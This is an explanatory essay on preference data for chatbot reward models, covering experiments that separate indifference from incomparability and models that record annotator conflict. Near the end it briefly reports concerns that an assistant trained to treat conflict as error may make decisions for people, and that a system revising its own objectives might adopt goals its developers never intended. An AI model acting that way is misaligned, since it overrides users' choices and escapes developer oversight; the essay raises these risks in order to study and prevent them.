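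A threshold that comes from limited perception should be large when differences are hard to see, as in two long answers about contract law, and should shrink if the annotator gets more time or a screen that highlights the differences. Unsettled weights should produce the widest range of ties when each response has a large and obvious advantage, and highlighting shouldn't narrow that range much. If a pair's threshold stays large after every aid to perception and grows with the opposing advantages, it is no longer a rival explanation to incomparability. It only measures how much one response can improve while the pair remains incomparable.

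### Evidence from money and gambles

Economists have run a test close to repeated improvements, using money. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) gave people lists in which each row offered a choice between a fixed gamble and a sure amount of money, which rose by a small step from row to row. In each row, people could answer that they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 87% of participants answered "unsure" at least once across all the questions.

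Everyone prefers more money to less, however small the increase. Someone who is unsure in three consecutive rows has seen the amount of money rise twice without coming to prefer it to the gamble, even though they would certainly take either increase by itself. A single threshold for all comparisons can't explain that, but a separate threshold for comparing money with gambles could. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that the payments gave people no strict incentive to report the range accurately.

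Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested the threshold explanation more directly. Their participants chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or left the choice to a random device. About half behaved as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts, and Cettolin and Riedl concluded that neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference could explain the pattern.

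In Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, 639 people compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and paid bonuses according to what the estimate predicted for a new choice. "Don't know" answers didn't enter the estimate, so people had a reason to use that option when a guess would make the estimate less accurate.

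39% of people answered "don't know" at least once, but in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have used "don't know" and "the same" differently. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% called the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. When the gambles differed, the "don't know" pairs were further apart on average than the pairs people called the same. Nielsen and Rigotti measured distance by treating each gamble's two payoffs as coordinates on a graph. The average distance was 4.7 for "the same" and 6.3 for "don't know" with one reference gamble, and 6.0 and 9.2 with the other. This fits the prediction from unsettled weights, because gambles that are far apart, with neither clearly better, tend to have large advantages on opposite sides. If people had said "don't know" simply because two gambles were too close to tell apart, we would expect the opposite.

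People may still answer "don't know" out of ignorance as well as conflict. Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs from another group of 200 people. When each of two gambles had its own hidden payoff, 36% said they didn't know, and about half did when needless arithmetic also obscured the payoffs. But doubt about the odds explains little of the main result. Of the people who felt certain how likely a verb was, 36% answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who felt unsure. In a version with stated odds, the figure was 37%.

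The experiment came close to including a small-improvement test, since some gambles paid more than others whatever the word turned out to be. If someone couldn't compare a gamble with the reference, any strict preference involving a better-paying gamble should have favored that gamble, and 87% did. For gambles that people had called "the same" as the reference, the figure was 89%. These percentages cover only strict preferences, so they don't show how often people still answered "same" or "don't know" when the payoff was higher, which is where indifference and incomparability should differ.

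### Choosing from a larger menu, and trading

In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a test that relies only on choices. An annotator who can't compare A and B will accept either. If the menu also includes A⁺, which is better than A, he rejects A but still accepts B. An indifferent annotator would reject B too, since she considers it no better than A. Eliaz and Ok treat two options as equal only if the person always accepts or rejects them together. They infer indecision if the person accepts both A and B from one menu, but accepts B and not A from another menu that offers both.

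In standard theory, the weak axiom of revealed preference rules out this pattern. Under the axiom, someone who chooses B and rejects A when both are available can never choose A when B is available. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker condition, which requires only that the chosen option not be inferior to the others.

This is another form of the small-improvement test and has the same weakness, because the annotator with a common threshold of 1 point would also drop A and keep B when A⁺ appears. Gerasimou (2021) also shows in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* that, under Eliaz and Ok's choice rule, any behavior that fits a person who is indifferent between some options also fits a person who can't compare them. The test can therefore find evidence of indecision but can't establish indifference.

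Trades can also help distinguish indifference from incomparability. A collector who won't swap print A for print B, and wouldn't swap B for A if she owned B, may be indifferent and not bother to trade, or she may be unable to compare them. If she owns B and someone offers her a better copy of A, she should accept if she is indifferent, but may still refuse if she can't compare A with B.

Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that such refusals can be rational. Read as preferences, they form a cycle, since she seems to value A at least as much as B, B at least as much as the better copy of A, and the better copy more than A. But refusing to swap never leaves her worse off. She would end up worse off only if she swapped freely, giving up the better copy for B and then B for the ordinary A. Nielsen and Rigotti describe Mandler's model as one in which tastes can leave some pairs of options unranked,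 while choices rank every pair but can form cycles. Refusing to swap is not conclusive evidence of incomparability, since people also keep things out of attachment. The test would also be hard to apply to preference data, because annotators don't own the responses they compare.

### Paying to put off a choice

An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, because she loses nothing by taking either option now. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore proposed in 2006 to count two options as incomparable when someone will pay a small price to postpone choosing between them, according to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017).

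In two experiments, with 161 and 121 participants, Costa-Gomes and colleagues had people choose from sets of up to five real headsets, and one in four won a headset. One group had to choose every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". That answer cost winners a small part of their cash if the computer later drew that set, and changing an earlier choice cost more.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
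|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | £7 | £8 |
| Cost of deferring | £1 | £0.50 |
| Cost of changing a choice | £4 | £6 |
| Could try the headsets before the final choice | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, people could defer to learn more, so a deferral might come from uncertainty. That explanation is less likely in the second, where waiting brought no new information. People may also defer to avoid the effort of choosing, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% of people deferred. The choices people did make were generally more consistent when they were free to defer.

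Gerasimou added a separate way to express indifference. His 282 participants chose among six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20, in 50 menus of two to four bundles, and they could select as many bundles as they liked. Anyone who selected everything on a menu kept the full £2.40 in cash and received one of the menu's bundles at random, so an indifferent person lost nothing by doing so. Half of the participants could also defer, at a cost of £0.30. He excluded nine people who always deferred or always selected everything.

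| Answer on menus of two bundles | Could defer (135 people) | Had to choose (138 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected one | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| Selected both | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| Deferred | 12.0% | – |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, removing the option to defer turned about three quarters of the deferrals into single choices and one quarter into selections of both. About one in six of the "both" answers in the forced group would then have come from people who would rather have deferred. The difference in "both" answers is small enough that chance could explain some of it, but undecided people may also press a "tie" button when they have no way to defer.

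Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's 50 answers. Under one of his models, a person selects every bundle that is at least as good as all the others on the menu, and defers if there is none. The person selects or rejects equally good bundles together, but never selects a bundle while one incomparable to it is available. This was the best model for 38 of the 135 people who could defer, with at most ten answers per person that didn't match it, and 30 of the 38 showed both indifference and indecision. Seven people fit it perfectly. One of them selected all of three bundles whenever they appeared without the other three, and deferred whenever the menu was a pair from those other three. None of the 100,000 simulated people who answered at random came as close to the model as these participants did.

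This is the best evidence here that the same person can give different answers for indifference and incomparability. But 44% of the participants fit none of Gerasimou's three models that closely, and gift cards are much easier to compare than long chatbot responses.

### Why repeating the question isn't enough

Showing people the same pair several times may not separate indifference from incomparability. An indifferent annotator might pick A three times out of six because either response will do. A torn annotator might give the same answers because honesty matters more to him on Monday and encouragement on Tuesday. So might someone who is guessing about the first three pages, or who isn't reading. A Bradley–Terry model would assign a reward margin of zero in all four cases.

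Researchers have interpreted such reversals in opposite ways. Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an attraction that stays stable over time and across irrelevant changes, so they treat a reversal as evidence that preferences are incomplete. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that counting every reversal as indifference would "probably make indifference all-pervasive" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024, *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*).

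Nielsen and Rigotti also had their participants compare the same gambles under a forced choice. In 14% of the cases where someone had stated a strict preference, they picked the other gamble when forced to choose. Pairs with more reversals also drew more "don't know" answers, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they aren't aware of, and by that standard 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. They also note that random variation in choices could produce the reversals. People would be more likely to reverse and less willing to commit when two gambles are close in value to them, so the correlations are consistent with either explanation.

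Repetition can change the answers too. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave 308 people the same 15 menus of gambles five times, with no feedback. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fit a stable ranking, nearly twice the share in the first. Some early reversals were evidently part of learning the task. Someone who is torn in the first round may also settle on an option afterward and keep choosing it, so consistent answers don't prove that they could compare the options when they first saw them.

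Repeated comparisons are more informative when they include A⁺⁺, an improved version of A. If an annotator splits evenly between A and B, reliably picks A⁺⁺ over A, and still splits evenly between A⁺⁺ and B, she can't be indifferent between A and B in the ordinary sense.

### A study with pairs of responses

A study of chatbot responses could combine these methods. For example, 200 annotators could each judge 30 pairs. In some pairs, one response would be more honest and the other more encouraging. Other pairs would contain two paraphrases, and others would require knowledge that many annotators lack. A few would contain identical responses, to check that annotators call them equal.

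Each pair would also have two improved versions of one response. The first would correct an error, and the second would also add a useful fact. The researchers would improve A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, so that people don't learn to favor one side. A separate group would check the improvements, and the researchers would keep only those that at least 90% of the group preferred to the previous version. The edits should hardly change length or tone, since annotators often disagree about those.

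For each pair, annotators could pick a response and rate how strongly they prefer it, accept either one, or pay a small fee to defer. Deferring cost between 6% and 14% of the starting cash in the headset and gift-card experiments, and here it might cost 20 cents of a $4 bonus. Deferred pairs would return at the end of the session, half of them with new information, such as an editor's opinion of the first three pages. The software would record response times.

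Whenever annotators accepted either response or deferred, they would later compare the improved versions with each other and with the unchanged response. They would also see the original pair again a few days later, because some ties are accidental. To test for a perceptual threshold, half of the annotators would see the main differences highlighted.

If people had no preference on 20% of the pairs, the study would yield about 1,200 cases. Under a common threshold with $\theta = 2$, equal starting scores and improvements that win 90% of the time, only about six ties should survive both improvements. Even a hundred such ties would be hard to reconcile with that model, provided the annotators who gave them had picked each improvement over the version before it.

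The table gives the predictions for a pair in which the researchers improved A.

| Measure | Indifference | Incomparability | Uncertainty | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, repeated | Accepts either, or picks vary | Defers, or picks vary until settled | Defers, or guesses vary | Varies, or always the same button |
| A⁺ against A | Picks A⁺ | Picks A⁺ | Picks A⁺ | Near chance |
| A⁺⁺ against B | Picks A⁺⁺ | Often still no preference | Often still no preference | Near chance |
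| Pays to defer | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, more if information will follow | Rarely |
| A against B after relevant information | No preference | Usually no preference | Often picks one | Near chance |
| Strength of any preference between A and B | Slight | Slight or strong | Usually slight | Unrelated to the pair |
| Response time | Moderate | Long | Long | Very short |

Comparing A⁺⁺ with B best separates indifference from incomparability, and providing the new information best separates incomparability from uncertainty. Careless annotators should stand out because they miss improvements that nearly everyone else accepts. A threshold specific to the pair would produce almost the same answers as incomparability, but highlighting the differences should break more ties if the cause is a threshold.

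The predictions about strength and time are the weakest. A torn annotator may choose "slightly better" as a compromise, or feel strongly about whichever concern is on his mind. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, strict preferences took 8.8 seconds on average, "the same" took 9.7 and "don't know" took 10.5, but the differences were not statistically significant. In Gerasimou's experiment, deferring a choice between two bundles took 6.2 seconds, about as long as selecting one, while selecting both took 7.9, perhaps because it needed an extra click. With chatbot responses, differences in reading time would add far more variation.

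Annotators also have less reason to pay to defer. Someone who wins a headset has to keep the one they chose, but an annotator gains nothing from picking the better feedback on a stranger's story, and so may not pay even when torn. A smaller version of the study could recruit people who want feedback on their own stories and give them the response they choose. Researchers could also ask annotators whether they feel torn and check whether their answers match their behavior.

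### What existing datasets contain

Existing preference datasets hold some of these measurements, but none of those described so far has the improved versions that the main test needs.

| Measurement | Closest existing data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Arena, MultiPref | The reason for the tie |
| Strength of preference | MultiPref, HelpSteer2-Preference, HelpSteer3-Preference | A tie option in the two HelpSteer sets |
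| Same person, same pair, asked again | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 75 comparisons | A larger sample |
| Deferral | Free skips in HelpSteer2 | A cost, and a later choice on the same pair |
| Response time | Total time on OpenAI's labeling screen | Times matched to each kind of answer |
| Improved versions of a tied response | None | All of it |
| The same pair with new information | None | All of it |

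OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT can't be used for this test, even though the same contractor ranked several responses to a prompt and could give ties. If A and B share a rank and A⁺ is above A, then A⁺ is automatically above B, so a ranking can't show that the contractor preferred A⁺ to A but not to B. The test needs separate judgments of each pair.

The typewriter-ribbon experiment was better structured because each secretary judged every pair separately. Suppose a secretary preferred ribbon 1 to ribbon 2 and ribbon 2 to ribbon 3, but had no preference between ribbons 1 and 4 or between ribbons 3 and 4. Her answers would have been inconsistent with a single threshold for all pairs. Detecting this pattern would require each secretary's own answers, because the totals for each pair don't show how any one secretary answered.

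MultiPref would be an easy place to start because it already has ties, strength ratings and separate labels from each annotator. Researchers could take pairs that an annotator called a tie, write two improvements to one response in each pair, and send the revised pairs back to the same annotator.

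## Models that record conflict and indifference separately

The small-improvement test needs several extra judgments for every tie. Letting annotators report that they are torn would take fewer, but it requires a model that can represent that answer. Flanigan and Si built such a model by changing one step in the usual calculation. Their model records the strength of the case for each response separately, while a standard reward model keeps only the difference between the two.

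### Valence and decisiveness

Suppose an annotator has several priorities, such as honesty and encouragement. Priority $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to one. Let $\delta_j$ be response A's lead over response B on that priority, from −1 to 1. The evidence for each response is

$$s_A = \sum_j w_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s_B = \sum_j w_j \max(-\delta_j, 0).$$

The sum of the two totals, $v = s_A + s_B$, is the valence, which measures how much the annotator's priorities have to say about the pair. The difference, $k = s_A - s_B$, is the decisiveness. Each has a threshold:

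| Condition | State |
|---|---|
| $v < \tau_v$ | Indifference |
| $v \geq \tau_v$ and $\lvert k \rvert < \tau_k v$ | Conflict |
| $v \geq \tau_v$ and $\lvert k \rvert \geq \tau_k v$ | Prefers the response with more evidence |

The first threshold is a fixed amount of evidence, while the second is a proportion. With $\tau_k$ at 0.4, the annotator has a preference only if at least 70% of the evidence is on one side.

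For example, an annotator might give honesty and encouragement a weight of 0.4 each and useful detail 0.2, with both thresholds at 0.4. The table shows three pairs of responses to the short story.

| Pair | A's lead on honesty, encouragement, detail | $s_A$ | $s_B$ | $v$ | $k$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and gentle feedback | 0.9, −0.8, 0 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.04 | Conflict |
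| Two paraphrases | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Indifference |
| A full critique and a one-line compliment | 0.9, −0.1, 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Prefers A |

The first two pairs have the same decisiveness, 0.04. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the Bradley–Terry reward margin is ten times the decisiveness, so a reward model would predict that A gets 60% of picks in both pairs. Only the valence, which a reward model doesn't have, distinguishes them.

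Answers in the model are noisy, and above the valence threshold the annotator picks A with probability $\sigma(10(k - \tau_k v))$. This is Rao and Kupper's formula with a tie threshold of $10\tau_k v$. The tie threshold grows with the total evidence, as expected if ties come from large advantages on opposite sides. For the blunt and gentle pair, the tie threshold is 2.72, and the annotator reports conflict 87% of the time, picks A 9% and picks B 4%.

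Because Flanigan and Si define indifference narrowly, a "conflict" answer can come from someone who judges the responses equally good, so it doesn't establish incomparability. An annotator in the model can also stay indifferent after a response improves. Improving one of the paraphrases by 0.1 on detail raises the valence by only 0.02, which leaves her indifferent. She would also be indifferent between the improved version and the original, so the small-improvement test, which requires her to prefer the improved version, would not apply. The model also has no state for an annotator who lacks the knowledge to judge, or for one who finds both responses bad, because it works only with differences between responses.

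### What forced answers do to the estimates

Flanigan and Si tested the model on simulated people who were choosing recipients for scarce goods. Each recipient had five features, and each simulated person had one priority per feature, with randomly drawn weights. A learning program received the features and had to infer the weights from pairwise comparisons. For each question, it selected from 50 random pairs the one predicted to give the most informative answer. The researchers repeated this for 40 sets of weights.

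In the first experiment, both thresholds were 0.25, and the program assumed that answers followed the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people's answers did follow it when they had a preference. When they were indifferent or conflicted, they still had to choose, and they did so using one of three habits. The table shows how much value the program's choices lost as a result, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available recipients.

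| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important priority that favors either side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the recipient more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The program typically made good choices even though it did not estimate the weights well. Flanigan and Si measured the error by adding up the differences between the true and estimated weights, a total that can be at most 2. The three habits produced errors of 14–24% of that maximum, while people who followed the Bradley–Terry formula throughout produced almost none.

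A systematic habit distorted the estimates more on average than a coin flip, because it pushed them in one direction. In 38 of 40 runs, people who went by their top priority made it look more important than it was. NVIDIA's rule that annotators should break ties in favor of the shorter response is also systematic. The simulation did not test length, but it suggests that such a rule could distort a reward model more than arbitrary picks would.

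### Reporting, forcing or dropping indecision

The second experiment compared ways of collecting answers over 100 questions. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

| Treatment of indecision | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| People report it and the program uses it | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| People must choose | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| People report it and the program drops it | 0.34 | 1.8% |

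The annotators who had to choose in this experiment answered exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, so the error of 0.16 is what a developer gets from ideal forced choices. Real forced choices would probably give a larger error.

Dropping undecided answers gave the worst results, with error rising to 0.62 at thresholds of 0.6. It wastes questions and also skews the sample, because the remaining answers come only from pairs with plenty of evidence mostly on one side. The program treats these answers as ordinary Bradley–Terry choices, so it may never reach the right weights, regardless of the number of questions. Forcing people to choose worked better than letting them report indecision only at the highest thresholds, where they were undecided about most pairs.

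The program can learn more from "I can't decide" than from a forced pick. Suppose honesty and encouragement are the only priorities, with weights $w$ and $1 - w$, and A leads by 1 on honesty while B leads by 1 on encouragement. Without noise, a forced pick of A shows only that $w$ is above 0.5. If the person can report conflict and $\tau_k$ is 0.4, picking A shows that $w$ is at least 0.7, picking B shows that it is at most 0.3, and reporting conflict shows that it is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each of these answers narrows the range more than a forced pick does.

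Some of the advantage comes from generous assumptions. The simulated people sometimes confuse conflict with a preference, but they always report indifference when the valence is below the threshold. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse an "undecided" button to save effort. They also warn that the gains may depend on the program choosing its own questions, since random questions may produce fewer or less useful reports of indecision. Most preference datasets contain pairs that nobody chose for this purpose. The program also learned one person's weights from that person's answers, whereas a reward model pools answers from many annotators, whose thresholds may differ.

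Knowing the thresholds in advance was not essential. A version of the program that had to estimate them learned almost as fast.

### One "undecided" answer or two

A program that received a single "undecided" answer for both conflict and indifference learned almost exactly as fast as one that received a different answer for each, so separating the two barely helped.

The likely reason is that the program had the features and could often infer the missing label from them. For example, if two recipients differ by 0.9 on every feature, the valence is 0.9 whatever the weights are, so an undecided person must be in conflict. If they differ by 0.1 on every feature, an undecided person must be indifferent. A separate label might add more for chatbot responses, because developers have no complete list of their features, but no experiment has tested this.

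Flanigan and Si give other reasons to record conflict and indifference separately. A forced pick looks like an endorsement even if the person was torn or didn't care, and anyone who uses the learned rule will repeat that mistake. Knowing where members of a group are indifferent makes agreement easier, because they can give way there without losing anything they care about. Conflict shows that a decision is morally difficult and that the people responsible should be open about the trade-off they are making.

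Neither answer helps with priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, someone has two goods to divide between a relative and a stranger, mostly wants equal shares, and slightly favors the relative. When this person is asked about one good at a time, the wish for equal shares is a reason to choose whoever doesn't get the other good. Since the question doesn't mention the other good, that wish cancels out and only the slight favoritism affects the answer. A reward model learned from these answers would give both goods to the relative. Someone who wants a chatbot to draw its examples from many countries has the same difficulty when comparing a response that mentions France with one that mentions Kenya. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words and using the comparisons only to estimate the weight of each priority.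 Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the related complaint that a preference ordering leaves out the reasons behind it.

### Can annotators tell the difference?

Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" option next to "equal" on preference forms would work. People would need to reliably distinguish incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty, which Wang thinks takes careful conceptual training. Training the whole population is hardly feasible, and relying on a few experts would make the data unrepresentative and less democratic.

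The evidence about indifference is fairly encouraging. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants seemed to use "the same" and "don't know" for different kinds of pairs. Some of Gerasimou's participants also used deferral and multiple selection in consistently different ways. Those who could not defer still revealed indifference without having to state it. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports that most of these 138 people came close to having a stable ranking, typically with more than three ties between different bundles.

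The word "incomparable" is a bigger problem, because people may respond to hard cases much as philosophers expect without choosing the label philosophers would. Messerli and Reuter (2017), in *Hard Cases of Comparison*, ran what they describe as the first experiments on hard cases. Most participants violated transitivity, which many philosophers regard as the mark of a hard case, but participants did not consider the options in some of these cases incomparable. Messerli and Reuter think the answers fit better with parity or rough equality, meaning that two options are only approximately equal.

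Wang's objection about uncertainty still holds, because a "don't know" in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment could come from missing information or from conflict. Flanigan and Si reread Keswani and colleagues' 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. This shows that indecision is common, but it doesn't show that people could name its cause.

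A form could avoid the philosophical terms by asking "How strong is the case for A?" and "How strong is the case for B?", each on a scale from 0 to 10. Two low ratings would suggest indifference, and two high ratings would suggest conflict. This is close to measuring $s_A$ and $s_B$ directly. A third question, whether any fact about the prompt or the responses would settle the choice, would help to identify uncertainty. The wording would need testing, because the way a question is asked can change even simple preferences. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment in which 48% of people chose an option when asked directly, but only 12% favored it under a procedure that had them match the two options in value.

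### Several reward models that must agree

Wang's own proposal is to build several reward models that give different weights to the same objectives, such as honesty and encouragement. This doesn't require a new label from annotators. If every model scores response A higher than response B, the system prefers A. If every model scores them equally, it is indifferent. If the models disagree, it treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. When the models disagree, a small improvement to A usually still leaves some of them scoring B higher, so the choice remains hard, as it should if the responses are incomparable.

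Wang presents this as a conceptual sketch and doesn't test whether it is feasible. The main difficulty is that reward models also disagree for reasons unrelated to values. Two models trained on the same data with the same objectives will give somewhat different scores, because training starts from random numbers and presents the data in a random order.

Requiring unanimity makes the system very sensitive to this noise. Suppose A is truly better by a margin of 0.5 under every weighting, and training adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each model's margin. Each model then ranks A higher 84% of the time, but all five models in a set do so only 42% of the time. The system would classify 58% of these easy choices as hard, or 97% with 20 models.

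A developer can measure the noise by training several copies of each model with the same weights on honesty and encouragement but different random starts. Disagreement among copies of the same model must come from training. If the copies with a high weight on honesty consistently choose A and those with a high weight on encouragement consistently choose B, the disagreement comes from the weights. More training data should reduce disagreement that comes from training, but not disagreement that comes from the weights.

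It would be simpler to train one model that scores honesty, encouragement and the other objectives separately, and to vary only the weights on those scores. All members of the set would then share the same training error, and they would disagree only because of their weights. An error in the honesty score could still make an easy choice look hard, but adding members would not multiply such mistakes.

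Indifference also needs a correction, because trained models almost never give two different responses exactly the same score. Wang's system would therefore report indifference almost only for identical responses. It would count two paraphrases as a hard choice if one model gave a margin of 0.03 and another gave −0.02. Flanigan and Si's valence threshold suggests calling a choice hard only when the models' margins are large and opposite in sign.

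The developer also has to choose the range of weights. Widening the range makes more choices hard, from none with a single weighting to nearly all with a wide enough range. Wang holds that the range should contain every permissible way of trading the objectives against one another, even if everyone has full information and agrees about values. Robust optimization, an engineering method, also considers many weightings, but unlike Wang's proposal it assumes that one of them is correct and unknown. Preference data can show which weights people use, but deciding which weights are permissible is a moral judgment.

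### Several scores, or a range of scores

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also replace the single score, but they learn several scores from choices in which a person may keep more than one option from a set. In their simulated example, the person has two hidden scores for each option and rejects an option only if another beats it on both.

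| Options | Hidden scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | (9.5, 3.1) and (7.3, 1.8) | X |
| X and Z | (9.5, 3.1) and (9.1, 8.9) | Keeps both |

Their method recovered the shape of both scores from 100 such choices. It can't recover the actual numbers, because stretching a score without changing its order leaves every choice the same.

They distinguish conflict between several scores from a second reason for keeping both options, which is that the options differ on a single score by less than the person can notice. They call only the conflict a proper instance of incomparability. A single "keep both" answer could have either cause, so the method can only tell them apart from a pattern across many choices.

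Requiring an option to win on every score is very strict. In the second row, Z is far ahead on one score and barely behind on the other, yet the person keeps both options. In Wang's extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake each do better on some objective. A method that discards only options beaten on every objective would therefore keep both, although nobody finds that choice hard. Limiting the range of weights, or requiring 70% of the evidence to favor one side, avoids this problem.

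A model could also give each response an interval of scores, such as 4 to 6, and prefer one response only if its whole interval lies above the other's. This rule misses small improvements. If blunt response A scores 4 to 6 and a corrected version, A⁺, scores 4.5 to 6.5, the intervals overlap and the model reports no preference, even though A⁺ is better by 0.5 under every weighting. The interval should therefore describe the margin between two responses. The margin of A⁺ over A is always 0.5, while its margin over the gentle response might run from −0.7 to 1.7.

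Benavoli and colleagues' method puts an interval around each score to show the uncertainty in its estimate of the person's preferences, and this interval narrows as the person makes more choices. An interval that represented the person's own unsettled weights would remain however much data was collected.

Benavoli and colleagues also prove that forced choices can make a reasonable person look irrational. Someone who can't compare two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a learner that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as error. This can affect whether an AI assistant acts immediately or lets the person decide. Earlier work that they build on found that an assistant has less reason to defer to someone it considers irrational, especially if it is confident of what the person wants. If the training data record conflict as error, the assistant may make decisions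 for people in the cases where they most need to think. Benavoli and colleagues overstate how often annotators of chatbot responses are forced to choose when they write that this is always the case. Arena and MultiPref allow ties, although neither offers a separate answer for conflict.

### What to do with a pair marked "conflict"

If training treats a conflict label as an ordinary tie, small improvements will again determine which kind of response it favors. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write A, A⁺ and the gentle response B, with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each reward with the group's average, here 0.07. Training therefore makes A⁺ more likely, because its reward is above average, and makes A and B less likely. The chatbot gives gentle feedback less often because a blunt response got a detail right.

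A developer could instead count only the comparisons that have a winner. A⁺ beats A, so A⁺ gains one point and A loses one. B conflicts with both and gets zero. Training then shifts probability from A to A⁺ and, at least at first, does not change the share of gentle feedback. This method needs a model that predicts conflict for new pairs and can still detect the small advantage of A⁺ over A, so its threshold for indifference must be low. None of the studies described here has tested this method.

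Keeping the balance between blunt and gentle feedback doesn't settle which one a user should get. Wang lists three things an AI agent could do with a hard choice: hand it to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve it by changing its own priorities. A chatbot is usually already talking to the person whose choice it is, so it can hand the choice over by asking one question. The writer of the short story may know whether they want a full critique before Friday, even if the annotator was torn.

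The developer can train this directly. For each pair marked "conflict", someone writes a third response that asks the writer which kind of feedback would help, or that gives the main criticism briefly and offers the rest. Annotators compare it with A and B. If they prefer it to both, the comparisons become two ordinary training pairs. The annotators should be people, because the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested gave lower scores to responses that asked what the user meant.

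The distinction between conflict and indifference matters a great deal when training a chatbot to ask users questions, although it hardly affected how fast Flanigan and Si's program learned. A chatbot trained to ask a question for every "undecided" pair would ask users to choose between paraphrases. For a pair marked "indifferent", it should give either response without asking.

Some conflicts don't justify a question either. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but usually not for a choice as serious as the one Sartre's student faced. Asking may also take too long, as it would for a self-driving car. A conflict label would therefore be more useful with a rating of how much the choice matters. For minor conflicts, the chatbot can pick one response and mention that it could have taken the other approach.

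Wang is more cautious about the third course. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, and no known method lets an AI system revise its objectives as people do. A system that could do so might adopt objectives its developers never intended, and some trade-offs between values may be for people to make anyway. Where a chatbot needs a consistent answer, for example on how bluntly to discuss a medical prognosis, the developer can choose a policy, publish it and train on it. The original conflict labels should stay in the dataset so that anyone who later revises the policy can see that the annotators were torn.
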